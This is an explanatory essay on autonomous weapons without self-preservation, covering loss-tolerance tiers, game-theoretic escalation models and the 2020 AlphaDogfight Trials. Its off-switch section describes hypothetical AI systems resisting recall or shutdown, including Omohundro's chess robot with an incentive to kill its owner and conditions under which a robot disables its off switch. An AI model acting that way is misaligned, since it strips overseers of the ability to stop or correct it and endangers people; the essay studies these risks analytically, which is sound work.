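# How removing self-preservation changes the tactics, escalation and control of autonomous weapons

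## Where self-preservation sits in a weapon system

Self-preservation in a weapon system is any weight that its crew, software or commander gives to the weapon's own survival. A pilot acts on it by breaking off an attack when the odds look bad, and an admiral does so by keeping an aircraft carrier out of missile range. For most of military history, these forms of caution occurred together because ships, tanks and aircraft carried people who wanted to survive. In an uncrewed system, meaning a vehicle or weapon with nobody aboard, they can be removed separately. Engineers can build it cheaply enough to throw away, programmers can train it without penalizing its destruction, and a commander can send it out with no plan to recover it.

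Weapons that do nothing to protect themselves are old. A shell cannot turn back, and a cruise missile is destroyed when it hits its target. The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, a 2024 plan for uncrewed aircraft that work alongside other forces, excludes cruise missiles from its definition of uncrewed systems. Users can now accept loss almost as readily in machines that patrol, manoeuvre against an opponent, meet foreign forces in peacetime and often fly home afterwards. The boundary between these machines and missiles is already blurry. One-way attack drones fly into their targets much like missiles, yet operators can recover and reuse some of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress. The effects on tactics, escalation and commanders' control depend on whose self-preservation has been removed.

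### Crew, software and commander

The most obvious source of self-preservation in a weapon system is its crew. People aboard a vehicle fear death and injury, and training turns that fear into habits such as keeping their distance, keeping an escape route, and not sacrificing their own aircraft to destroy an enemy's. Taking people out of the vehicle removes the physical danger to them but not necessarily the habits, because someone on the ground may still be flying it and may still worry about blame or the cost of losing it.

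Software has self-preservation only if somebody puts it there, on purpose or by accident. Many combat programs learn by trial and error to maximise a reward function, a numerical score that their designers choose. Suppose a simulated fighter earns 1 point for shooting its opponent down, loses 1 point if the opponent shoots it down, and scores 0 for turning away. Now take a head-on pass that gives it a 30% chance of a kill, a 40% chance of its own loss, and otherwise no result. The pass is worth 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 points on average, so training will push the program towards turning away. Delete the penalty and the identical pass is worth +0.3. The aircraft, its gun and its aim are all the same as before; only the scoring has changed. (The argument over why a program beat a human pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest of 2020, is partly an argument about penalties of this sort.)

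For the commander, self-preservation means weighing what their side would lose, in lives, money and future use, if the enemy or an accident destroyed a weapon. Concern for the equipment, as well as the crew, can lead commanders to hold back crewed forces. In *Empowering the Edge*, two retired generals, Hinote and Ryan, argue that modern equipment has become valuable enough to discourage its use in battle. They add that uncrewed systems of every price, from commercial drones to large military aircraft, count as more expendable than crewed ones. That ranking is probably right, but an uncrewed aircraft can be more expendable than a crewed one and still be very valuable.

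The MQ-4C Triton, a US Navy reconnaissance aircraft that a crew operates from the ground, shows that a military can have good reason to preserve an aircraft with nobody aboard to fear for their life. On 9 April 2026 a Triton over the Persian Gulf signalled an emergency, descended from 52,000 feet to 9,500 feet and disappeared from flight-tracking sites. The Navy's mishap entry, quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026), recorded a crash and "no injury to personnel". Responsible Statecraft's *$240 million drone vanishes into thin air* puts the aircraft's cost at $238 million. Breaking Defense reported that the Navy had received only 20 of a planned 27 Tritons as of 2025, and that the budget proposal for fiscal 2027 requested no more, so the crash took roughly a twentieth of the fleet.

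A property rule made some US Army soldiers hesitate to launch small drones, even though the drones were relatively cheap and losing one posed no danger to the operator. The Army had bought them to give units an edge in dangerous places, but Breaking Defense (2025) found that it listed every drone as "nonexpendable property". Losing one, even in combat, triggered a Financial Liability Investigation of Property Loss, or FLIPL, which could end with docked pay. Colonel Nick Ryan, who directs the Army's capability manager for uncrewed aircraft, said that one model was known as "the flying FLIPL" and that soldiers never wanted to fly it. Breaking Defense also reported that soldiers might even put themselves at risk to recover a fallen drone and so avoid the investigation.

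Self-preservation would exist only in the software if the simulated fighter's program, trained with its penalty in place, were installed in a cheap jet with no remote pilot. There would be no crew to feel afraid, and the commander might not much mind losing the jet, but the program would still turn away from the bad pass because turning away scored better in training. The owner might find that a nuisance, but the opposite mismatch looks more serious. A program trained without the penalty, flying an aircraft that its owner cannot replace, will accept trades that the owner would have refused. The common remark that drones have no fear of death is true of the empty cockpit, but the software and the commander may still act to protect the aircraft.

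### Expendable, attritable and survivable

Militaries sort uncrewed systems by how much a loss matters to them. An expendable system makes one trip, and its user plans to destroy or abandon it. An attritable system is reusable but cheap enough that its user can accept losing it often. A survivable system is one its user means to bring home, much as if it had a crew. The Royal Air Force (RAF) divides its uncrewed aircraft this way. A fiscal 2024 bill that passed the US House of Representatives did the same for "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones, and set a price cap for each category.

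| Term | What the user expects | RAF tier | Cap in the House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expendable, or "disposable" | One mission or very few, no recovery | 1 | $3 million |
| Attritable | Return from the mission, with losses acceptable | 2 | $10 million |
| Survivable, or "exquisite" | Return, with loss acceptable only for the most valuable missions | 3 | $25 million |

The Air Force opposed fixed cost targets, and Congress left the caps out of the final act.

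"Attritable" is the least clearly defined of the three words. In *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a report for a Pentagon information centre, Milonas, Knight and Hundman (2024) warn against confusing it with "expendable". Users don't intend to lose an attritable aircraft, but a commander may tolerate a higher rate of loss. They describe a spectrum that runs from things the user intends to lose to crewed aircraft, which the user always plans to recover. The first official use they cite is a 1999 test report that called the Predator drone attritable because the air vehicle cost less than $3.5 million. By 2020 the Air Force was suggesting $2 million to $20 million. The Army uses the word for its Launched Effects drones, which work out at about $501,000 each, and Milonas and colleagues use it for a small Skydio reconnaissance drone that starts at about $39,800. The highest of these prices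 is about 500 times the lowest. In 2024 the House Armed Services Committee complained that the Pentagon's definition "remains ambiguous".

A single agreed cost figure would not settle which aircraft count as attritable either, as the MQ-9 Reaper shows. The Reaper is a large, remotely piloted US aircraft for surveillance and strikes. The Air Force puts its cost at $30 million to $50 million, depending on sensors and weapons, but Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet* reports that the manufacturer confirmed a price of around $16 million. At that price, the Reaper falls within the Air Force's range for attritable aircraft. After the war with Iran began, the United States lost at least 45 of its roughly 185 Reapers between the end of February and mid-August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones*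 (2026). Some crashed when the communications link failed.

The Air Force had ended production of this model in 2020, and in June The Washington Times (2026) found no active production line and no funded plan for replacements. Losses averaged about eight a month over the war, and at that rate the remaining 140 or so would last around 17 months. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) explains that the original schedule for a cheaper successor allowed 21 months from the award of contracts to a full-scale prototype. The Air Force has since ordered its officials to move faster. Because lost aircraft can't be replaced soon, the model is hardly attritable, whatever it cost to buy.

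Stock and replacement time therefore belong in the definition. European Security & Defence (2021) argued that a force needs enough attritable aircraft to keep operating after it loses several, and cited an estimate that factories might build one in weeks, against 18 months for a crewed combat aircraft. In Small Wars Journal's *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026), James Giordano and John Bitterman call a system attritable only if industry can replace it as fast as combat consumes it, which depends on scarce materials, suppliers and software updates. By their calculation, at $35,000 a drone, losing 10,000 a month costs $350 million a month in production alone, and losing 200,000 costs $7 billion. They also count what an enemy learns from a captured wreck as a loss, and they worry that planned losses may desensitise the people who order them. The seven-level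 scale they propose for rating attritability is still only a concept, but the Reaper's record supports the reasoning behind it.

How much a drone's survival matters also depends on the mission. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force brigadier general who oversaw a unit of drone pilots, told Task & Purpose that he would much rather lose Reapers than send up a hundred aircraft to rescue one pilot. He also called the losses "a big deal" because no other aircraft stood ready to take over the Reaper's work across several regional commands. On a given day over Iran, losing a Reaper is far less serious than having a downed pilot to rescue, but over a year the same loss may leave another commander without surveillance.

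### Remote operation and autonomy

Many uncrewed aircraft have remote pilots. The RAF strategy repeats NATO's definition of a remotely piloted aircraft as one controlled from a remote station by a pilot trained and certified to the same standard as the pilot of a crewed aircraft. By contrast, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that this definition depends on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is. States have not agreed on an international definition.

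The directive also defines two intermediate categories. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can select targets itself while a person watches and can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives examples that show how the same hardware could be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on the user's orders. The Israeli Harpy, which from the early 1990s could find and attack radar emitters by itself, was arguably autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence says the same of the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. By contrast, the Altius, a drone made by the American firm Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, but the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack.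 In 2026 a White House memorandum told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so these definitions may change.

Whether a weapon system has people aboard is therefore separate from whether a person chooses its targets. A remotely operated vehicle has no one aboard, but a person still chooses the target. An autonomous weapon makes that choice itself, and it can be mounted on a crewed vehicle, as with the automatic guns that some warships carry against incoming missiles.

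The distinction matters most for escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a confrontation, because much of the evidence there concerns remotely operated aircraft. Some of that evidence should also apply to autonomous weapons. When an aircraft with no one aboard is shot down, its government has lost no crew, whether a remote pilot or software was flying it. Evidence about what happened before the shot applies less well, because a remote pilot can hesitate, call a superior or sense that something is wrong, while software will hold back only if someone has designed it to.

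### Three questions and the evidence for them

The first question is whether weapons use different and more effective tactics when their own loss matters little. Formal models can show what follows from a given penalty for losing the weapon, but they can't establish how large that penalty really is. In simulated dogfights, researchers can change the reward function and watch the tactics change, although no real aircraft are at risk. Test flights add real air and sensors, along with safety limits because the aircraft has to land. Combat records of pilots and machines that nobody expected back show what such attacks achieved, but it is hard to separate their effects from those of other events in the war.

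Removing the crew could make a clash less likely to escalate, because there is nobody to avenge, or more likely, because both sides take bigger risks. Wargames and surveys can present the same incident with and without a crew aboard, which is as close to an experiment as the subject allows, but participants know that no war will follow. Real incidents have real stakes, but they are few and differ in much more than whether somebody was aboard.

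Control means whether the people responsible for an expendable weapon can still understand, direct, recall and stop it. Doctrine and law set out what forces are supposed to do, which is weak evidence of what they will do under pressure. In studies of human oversight, researchers observe people supervising machines, usually with far less at stake than in a battle.

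## Formal models of fighting when one's own loss costs little

### The choice to attack and the choice to wait

The rule that made the simulated fighter turn away from a bad head-on pass applies equally to a commander deciding whether to send an aircraft against a defended bridge. Let p be the chance that the attack succeeds and V the value of success. Let q be the chance of losing the aircraft and C its own-loss cost, which counts the lives, money and future use lost with it. Attacking is better than staying away when pV is greater than qC.

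For example, an attack might have a 0.5 chance of success (p), a value of 10 if it succeeds (V) and a 0.4 chance of losing the aircraft (q). With a crewed aircraft whose own-loss cost (C) is 100, the attack is worth 5 − 40 = −35, so a sensible commander would not attack. With an uncrewed aircraft whose own-loss cost is 1, the same attack is worth 5 − 0.4 = +4.6. Attacking is worthwhile only when C is below 12.5. Cutting C from 100 to 20 would therefore not change the decision, however much money it saved, but cutting it from 13 to 12 would.

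A lower own-loss cost can also change how a force attacks. Suppose the commander could instead fire from long range, with a 0.2 chance of hitting the bridge and a 0.01 chance of losing the aircraft. This option is worth 2 − 0.01C, where C is the cost of losing the aircraft. At a cost of 100 it is worth +1, so the commander has the crewed aircraft fire from long range, where it usually misses. At a cost of 1 it is worth +1.99, but flying in close is worth +4.6, so the commander sends the uncrewed aircraft in close.

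The defenders of the bridge have a problem too. If they bring up more guns and raise q from 0.4 to 1, so that every attacker is lost, the cheap aircraft's attack is still worth 5 − 1 = +4, provided half the attacks still hit the bridge. Threatening the aircraft barely matters any more. They have to lower p, by shooting attackers down before they release their weapons, or else threaten something that the other side values more. (All of this treats C as constant, whereas for aircraft that nobody is replacing, like the Reapers, it rises as losses mount.)

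Once a weapon is near its target, the person or software controlling it may also have to choose between firing now and watching longer to confirm the target. Suppose that watching adds 0.2 to the chance of losing the weapon and cuts the chance of a wrongful killing by 0.1. Let W be the weight the decision-maker gives to a wrongful killing, and C the weight given to losing the weapon. Waiting is better when 0.1W is greater than 0.2C, which means W must be more than twice C. A crewed vehicle with a C of 100 should therefore wait only if W is above 200, while for a machine with a C of 1 the threshold is 2. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for lethal robots partly because they could be patient in this way.

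The table below combines the two choices to show how much depends on W. Success is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the weapon waits. Attacking at once carries a 0.4 chance of losing the weapon and a 0.15 chance of a wrongful killing. Waiting raises the chance of losing the weapon to 0.6 and lowers the chance of a wrongful killing to 0.05.

| Own-loss cost C | Weight W | Attack at once | Wait, then attack | Best choice |
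|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −42.5 | −57.5 | Stay away |
| 100 | 1 | −35.15 | −55.05 | Stay away |
| 1 | 50 | −2.9 | +1.9 | Wait, then attack |
| 1 | 1 | +4.45 | +4.35 | Attack at once |

If the penalty for losing the weapon is high, it stays away whatever the value of W, the penalty for killing the wrong people. If the penalty for its loss is low, it attacks whether W is high or low, but W determines whether it looks carefully first. A human pilot may be reluctant to kill the wrong people without being told to be, but a program's reward function contains no W unless its designers include one. When W is zero, waiting only adds risk, so a weapon with a low penalty for its own loss will wait and look only if its designers have made W high enough.

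Setting W at 50 and C at 1 treats a wrongful killing as fifty times as bad as a lost aircraft, but an officer and a lawyer might reasonably choose very different figures. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) saw a major difficulty in applying game theory to people, because it means putting financial reward, injury and death on a single scale.

### Hawks, doves and one-sided costs

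Unlike the two inequalities, the hawk-dove game includes an opponent who also makes choices. It grew out of a 1973 paper in which the biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price tried to explain why animals of the same species seldom use their most dangerous weapons on each other. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) sets out a simple version with two strategies. A hawk escalates until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured. A dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates.

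Let V now be the value of the prize and C the cost of an injury. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning the prize or getting hurt, so each averages (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a dove takes V and the dove gets nothing. Two doves average V/2 each. If nearly everyone is a dove, hawks do very well and become more common. If nearly everyone is a hawk and injuries are serious, doves do better by keeping out of trouble. The mix settles where both strategies earn the same. Writing h for the share of hawks, that happens when

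h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V = (1 − h)V/2,

which gives h = V/C as long as V is below C. With a prize worth 4, the share of hawks is 40% when an injury costs 10 and 80% when it costs 5. Once the cost falls to 4 or less, everybody is a hawk.

Halving the loss from each injury (C) from 10 to 5 doubles the average damage per contest, from 1.6 to 3.2. The share of hawks rises from 40% to 80%, so two hawks meet in 64% of contests instead of 16%, and injuries become four times as common. The average payoff to each contestant falls from 1.2 to 0.4. Reducing C lowers payoffs only while C stays above V. When C is 1, everyone fights every time and still averages 1.5, more than the original 1.2. Owners of very cheap machines could therefore find constant fighting quite tolerable, but the payoffs exclude harm to people living beneath it.

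The game so far assumes that both contestants face the same costs. Memorial University's teaching notes *Evolutionary Game Theory* warn that it does not model competition between two different species, and a contest between an uncrewed force and a crewed one is somewhat similar. The share V/C no longer applies when only one side's cost falls. The University of Helsinki's *Asymmetric games (bimatrix games)* mentions the extreme case, in which the stronger contestant never gets hurt, and shows that a game with two distinct roles has no stable mix of strategies, so each side settles on a single strategy.

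The prize is still worth 4. Side A sends machines with an own-loss cost of 1, and side B sends crews with an own-loss cost of 10. If B escalates, A averages (4 − 1)/2 = +1.5 by fighting and gets 0 by retreating. If B only displays, A gets 4 by escalating and 2 by displaying. A therefore does better by escalating whatever B does. B knows this, so it retreats without a fight and gets 0, because fighting would bring it an average of (4 − 10)/2 = −3.

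A can count on winning the prize only if its cost drops below the prize's value. If A's cost fell only from 10 to 5, A would still lose 0.5 on average in a real fight, and two arrangements would be stable: A escalates and B gives way, or B escalates and A gives way. If B also buys machines that lower its cost to 1, both sides escalate every time, so in this model the quiet period lasts while only one side has them.

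B's retreat also depends on B knowing that A's losses matter little to A. Maynard Smith and Parker studied other asymmetries, in the value of the prize and in the odds of winning, and concluded that a visible difference will usually settle a contest without escalation. When contestants can't judge the difference reliably, both may think they have the advantage, and fights become more common. The lack of a pilot on board doesn't reliably show how much an owner would mind losing an aircraft. The uncrewed Triton, for example, costs $238 million.

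Real forces also have more than two strategies. In their 1973 paper, Maynard Smith and Price let contestants change their behaviour during a contest and found that the stable strategy was retaliation, which means displaying but escalating if the other side does. Maynard Smith and Parker report that later work found a second stable outcome, a mixture of hawks and "bullies", which escalate but back down if their opponent fights back. Retaliation looks much more like military practice than permanent hawkishness does. With the simple payoffs above, a hawk in a population of retaliators gets (V − C)/2 where a retaliator gets V/2, so always escalating lowers its payoff by C/2 per contest. That reduction is 5 when C, the loss from an injury, is 10, and 0.5 when C is 1. Retaliation therefore still deters a machine whose loss matters little, but less strongly.

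Escalation can also vary by degree. In another of Maynard Smith and Parker's games, each contestant chooses how much risk of serious injury to accept before giving way. Their formula implies an average risk of V/(V + C), where V is the value of the prize and C is the loss from an injury. With a prize worth 4, the average is about 29% when the loss is 10 and 44% when it is 5. This increase is smaller than the rise from 40% to 80% hawks, but it is in the same direction.

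In all these games, natural selection spreads the strategies that do best over many contests. There are few governments, and they may never have faced a similar crisis before, so the exact percentages mean little for them. Combat programs that learn over millions of simulated fights against copies of themselves are probably a closer match.

### Bargaining and the price of war

Governments, unlike hawks and doves, can talk and divide the prize. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fight instead. Two states, A and B, dispute something divisible, such as territory, whose total value is set at 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B with probability 1 − p. War costs A c(A) and B c(B), both measured relative to the value of what is in dispute. On average, war is worth p − c(A) to A and 1 − p − c(B) to B. Both sides therefore prefer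 a peaceful division to war whenever A's share lies between p − c(A) and p + c(B). The width of that range is the sum of the two costs.

Fearon illustrates this with two sides, A and B, dividing $100. Fighting costs each side $20 and gives it an even chance of winning it all, so fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Both prefer any split that gives them more than $30, which leaves a bargaining range $40 wide. If fighting cost each side only $5, it would be worth $45 to each, and the range would shrink to $10. If only A's cost fell to $5, A would insist on at least $45 while B would still settle for $30. A's share would then fall between $45 and $70, a narrower range than the original $30 to $70 and one that favours A.

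As long as fighting causes any loss, some room remains for a settlement that both sides prefer to war. The prospect of small losses alone therefore does not explain a war between rational governments. Fearon gives most weight to two obstacles that stop governments from finding a settlement or trusting it: private information that they have reasons to misrepresent, and promises that they cannot bind themselves to keep. He accepts that an indivisible prize could also cause a war, but finds this explanation less convincing because governments can usually trade other things to even out a deal.

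Both of these main obstacles are harder to overcome when fighting costs a side little. One is private information. Suppose A is about to seize part of the $100 and leave B to accept the loss or fight, and war is worth $50 to each side minus its own cost. A thinks war is equally likely to cost B $10 or $30, so the least B will accept is equally likely to be $40 or $20. If A takes $60, B always gives in. If A takes $80, B gives in half the time and fights the other half, so A averages half of $80 plus half of what war is worth to it. When war costs A $20, the larger grab averages $55, and A does better to take the safe $60. If A's cost falls to $5 while B's possible costs stay the same, the larger grab averages $62.50, so A gains by running a 50% risk of war.

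The other obstacle matters most when striking first brings an advantage. If A wins with probability 0.6 when it attacks first and 0.4 when B does, the advantage is worth 0.2. Fearon shows that no peaceful division can hold without outside enforcement once this advantage exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. If each side's cost is 0.2, matching the $20 in his example, the total is 0.4 and peace can hold. If each side's cost is 0.05, the total is 0.1, and at least one side would gain by attacking under any division. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way, even in July 1914, and thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to aggravate other causes of war. He also finds that a state expecting to grow weaker has more reason to attack early when the expected decline is large relative to its costs of war.

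These results are easy to overinterpret, because the costs in Fearon's model are those of a whole war, including dead civilians, wrecked cities and lost trade, and taking pilots out of aircraft removes only some of them. The reduction might be slight against an enemy that can bomb the capital, but it could be nearly total in a small operation against an opponent that cannot strike back.

Fearon also treats each state as if it were one person who both decides on war and suffers its losses. He says it is very important in practice that leaders may order wars whose harm falls on soldiers and citizens, but he leaves this possibility out of his analysis. His analysis therefore misses part of the effect of uncrewed weapons. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* includes political harm to leaders among the losses from using force that autonomous weapons reduce. A leader who no longer has to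 explain dead crews to voters may take risks that the country as a whole would refuse. This is a form of moral hazard, in which people take more risks because failure hurts them less.

The model also has only one step, from peace to war, while real crises have many. In the doctoral dissertation *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) argues that drones make states use force more often but make each use less likely to escalate, partly because a lost drone leaves no crew to avenge. The dissertation reports wargame results that support this. Drones can also gather intelligence that reduces the uncertainty behind many wars. In Fearon's terms, they might lower the cost of fighting and reduce private information at the same time, and the model does not determine which effect would be larger.

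### Costly signals and cheap threats

A could work out how much it can safely take from B if it knew how much B would lose in a war. Fearon shows that A cannot learn this from B's word alone, because B would want to look tough however much it stood to lose. A signal is informative only if a less determined state would be unwilling to send it, which usually means that sending it must involve some loss or risk. Mobilising troops can be such a signal, but it can also start the war it was meant to prevent.

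Risking soldiers' lives is an especially persuasive way to show commitment to a fight. Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that an army could prove it would fight by burning the bridge behind it. During the Cold War, the United States kept thousands of troops in Germany. They could not have won a ground war against the Soviet Union, but a Soviet invasion would have killed some of them, and their deaths would have drawn in the United States and its nuclear forces. Drones on the same border would have shown much weaker commitment, because Washington could have accepted their loss without going to war.

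Zegart thinks that drones may reverse this reasoning. She divides cost into "blood, treasure, and political will" and argues that a costly commitment shows that a government is willing to start fighting, but not that it will continue. The public may tire of a ground war as casualties rise. A government that can attack "all day long, with no risk to me", as she puts it, loses so little that it can keep going for years, and its threat is believable because its enemy knows this.

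Zegart's evidence includes a 2015–2017 survey of 259 foreign military officers studying at American military colleges. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reports that she took the results as a challenge to the belief in costly signals. Her claim is narrower than the slogan about turning deterrence on its head. It concerns a state with advanced armed drones facing a state that has no armed drones. These advanced drones were essentially uncrewed fighter jets, then still in development. She also expects the targets of such threats to develop countermeasures. The survey measured officers' beliefs about threats, which may differ from how their governments would respond to one.

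Schelling and Zegart are to some extent writing about different costs, Schelling about the cost of sending a signal and Zegart about the cost of carrying out a threat. In the earlier example, with p = 0.5, V = 10 and q = 0.4, a threat to attack with a crewed aircraft is hard to believe because the threatener would lose 35 by carrying it out. With a cheap drone the threatener would gain 4.6, so the threat is believable. But a government that cares only slightly about the dispute would make the same attack, so an opponent learns almost nothing from it about whether the attacker would send soldiers if the drones failed. Zegart's argument therefore works for a threat of more drone strikes, but much less well for a threat of anything beyond them.

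A threat also works only if the target believes that giving in will end the attacks. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) quotes an article in which Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto call armed drones "poor instruments of coercion in counterterrorism". They accept that constant surveillance and low-risk strikes increase what terrorist groups lose by carrying on. But they argue that the same qualities make it harder to send clear threats and offer credible assurances of restraint. This is Fearon's problem of promises again, because an attacker that loses almost nothing by continuing a campaign also loses almost nothing by resuming it after the target has made concessions.

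### Recall and the off switch

In each of these models, the people who send the weapon can call it back. Suppose instead that software decides whether to obey a recall order, and that its reward function gives 10 points for completing the mission and nothing for anything else. If the mission has a 0.5 chance of success, carrying on has an expected score of 5 points, while obeying the recall scores 0 because the mission is not completed. A program that chooses the action with the highest expected score will carry on if it can, even though its reward function gives no points for survival.

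The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made a general version of this argument in 2008. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, so survival is useful to it even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot can't win if it is unplugged, so it has an incentive to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If it expects its owner to keep trying, it has an incentive to kill the owner, since its goal attaches no penalty to murder. The same reasoning applies in the 2023 story of a simulated US Air Force drone that attacked its own operator, which turned out to be a thought experiment.

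A one-way attack drone with a program of this type would evade anything that might stop it before it reached the target, then destroy itself on arrival. Giving no weight to a weapon's survival therefore does not make it easy to stop, and may make it harder. If the own-loss penalty C is added back to the reward function, and a recalled weapon gets home safely, carrying on is worth pV − qC and going home is worth 0. When C is 100, carrying on is worth −35, so the program turns back. When C is 1, carrying on is worth +4.6, so the recall order is an obstacle to the higher reward.

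One possible repair is to award the program points for obeying a recall. If it gets 3 points, carrying on is still better at 4.6. If it gets 6, it gains by provoking a recall, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. It has no preference only at exactly 4.6, and the right figure changes whenever the odds of success change. Soares and colleagues studied this kind of adjustment in 2015. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best Soares and colleagues could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

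Critics of Omohundro have replied that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. The arithmetic above answers that objection, but others are stronger. The argument applies only to a program that can foresee the effect of a recall order and has some way of avoiding it. Plenty of guidance software has neither ability, and engineers can put the cut-off in a separate circuit that the program cannot reach. Orseau and Armstrong also showed in 2016 that, under certain conditions, some learning methods arrive at the same behaviour they would have reached without interruptions, so the program doesn't learn to avoid them. Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, argues that properly engineered self-preservation need not endanger people. A heavy penalty for harming the operator would stop the chess robot from killing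 its operator, but it would not stop a weapon from ignoring its radio, because doing so harms no operator and still scores 4.6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a different repair, which was to make the machine uncertain about its goal. In their off-switch game, a robot aims to do whatever is best for a human but is uncertain of the value, U, of its proposed action to the human. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or press the off switch. A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative.

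Suppose a drone's program has found a vehicle and estimates a 0.9 chance that striking it would be worth +10 to the commander and a 0.1 chance that it would be worth −20, because the vehicle is an ambulance. Striking at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7. If the program waits for the commander's decision and the commander can tell whether the vehicle is an ambulance, only the good strike goes ahead, so waiting is worth 9. The gain of 2 is the program's incentive not to disable the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human this incentive is never negative, and that it is above zero whenever the robot is unsure whether the action's value to the human is positive or negative. The robot benefits from the switch because the human's decision contains information the robot lacks.

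The result holds only if the program is uncertain about the strike's value and the commander is competent. If the program is certain that the strike is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance that the commander will wrongly press the switch makes striking at once the better choice. If the program is uncertain but the commander makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the target is, waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 2e. This falls below 7, the value of striking at once, when e passes about 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be wrong to offer the toddler an off switch. A tired operator with a poor video link is more reliable than a toddler, but could still make the wrong decision more than 18% of the time.

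For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, they derive a formula that brings these conditions together. In slightly simplified symbols, the incentive to defer is

σ²r − |μ|k.

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, σ² is the variance of its beliefs (a measure of its doubt), k is the chance that the human will overrule the robot's best guess, and r is how strongly the human's permission depends on the true value of the action. The robot has more reason to defer when it is in doubt and the human has good judgement, and less when it is confident or expects to be overruled. If presses of the switch are random, r is zero and the robot never gains by deferring. An enemy who sends false recall orders whenever a strike would hurt them would make r negative, and the robot should then ignore the switch. A weapon of this design would need a secure way to check who was pressing the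 switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that exaggerating the uncertainty makes the robot easier to correct but less effective. The loss of effectiveness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. A commander who wanted fast attacks would have a motive to reduce the robot's uncertainty.

Later work has questioned the mathematics as well as the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot would choose under any pattern of beliefs or mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the problem as a game in which players' moves convey information, and repeats the warning that a robot too certain of what an "irrational" human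 wants has less incentive to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot in their game makes a single decision and can learn about its goal only from the human. A robot with another source of information, such as a drone with good cameras, might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

The assumption that the robot aims to do what the human wants is the furthest from current weapons. A program trained to maximise a fixed score for kills or completed missions has no uncertainty about its goal that a commander could resolve, so a recall order only lowers its score.

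## The 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials and why the machine won

In August 2020 a computer program shot down an experienced US Air Force pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, had trained the program by trial and error, and its most common tactic was to fly almost straight at an opponent with its gun on target. The trials partly support the popular explanation that the program won because it lacked self-preservation, but the evidence is stronger for its win over a rival program than for its win over the pilot. If that explanation is correct, removing self-preservation might be enough to make a fighter aircraft much deadlier.

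### The contest and its results

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, set up the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme to build pilots' trust in combat software. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the laboratory's account. Eight teams, including Lockheed Martin, a Georgia Tech research institute and several small companies, started in September 2019. They took part in trials in November and January, an extra round in May 2020, and a final from 18 to 20 August. Because of the pandemic, the final was a live broadcast instead of the planned gathering in Nevada.

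At the first trial, the programs struggled just to fly the aircraft, according to *DARPA*, Aviation Week's article on the final. By January, pilots thought the flying looked a lot like their own basic manoeuvres, said Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA.

Every fight set one simulated F-16 against another, both armed only with guns. An aircraft lost if gunfire reduced its "health" to zero or if it went below the "hard deck", a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet. A fight that reached 300 seconds was a draw. The simulator gave each program its opponent's exact position, speed, direction and remaining health. In the last rounds, both aircraft started from neutral positions.

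Heron's program, Falco, beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in its semi-final and Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills by Falco against other programs and 16 losses over the whole event, so Falco won 93% of the fights that had a winner.

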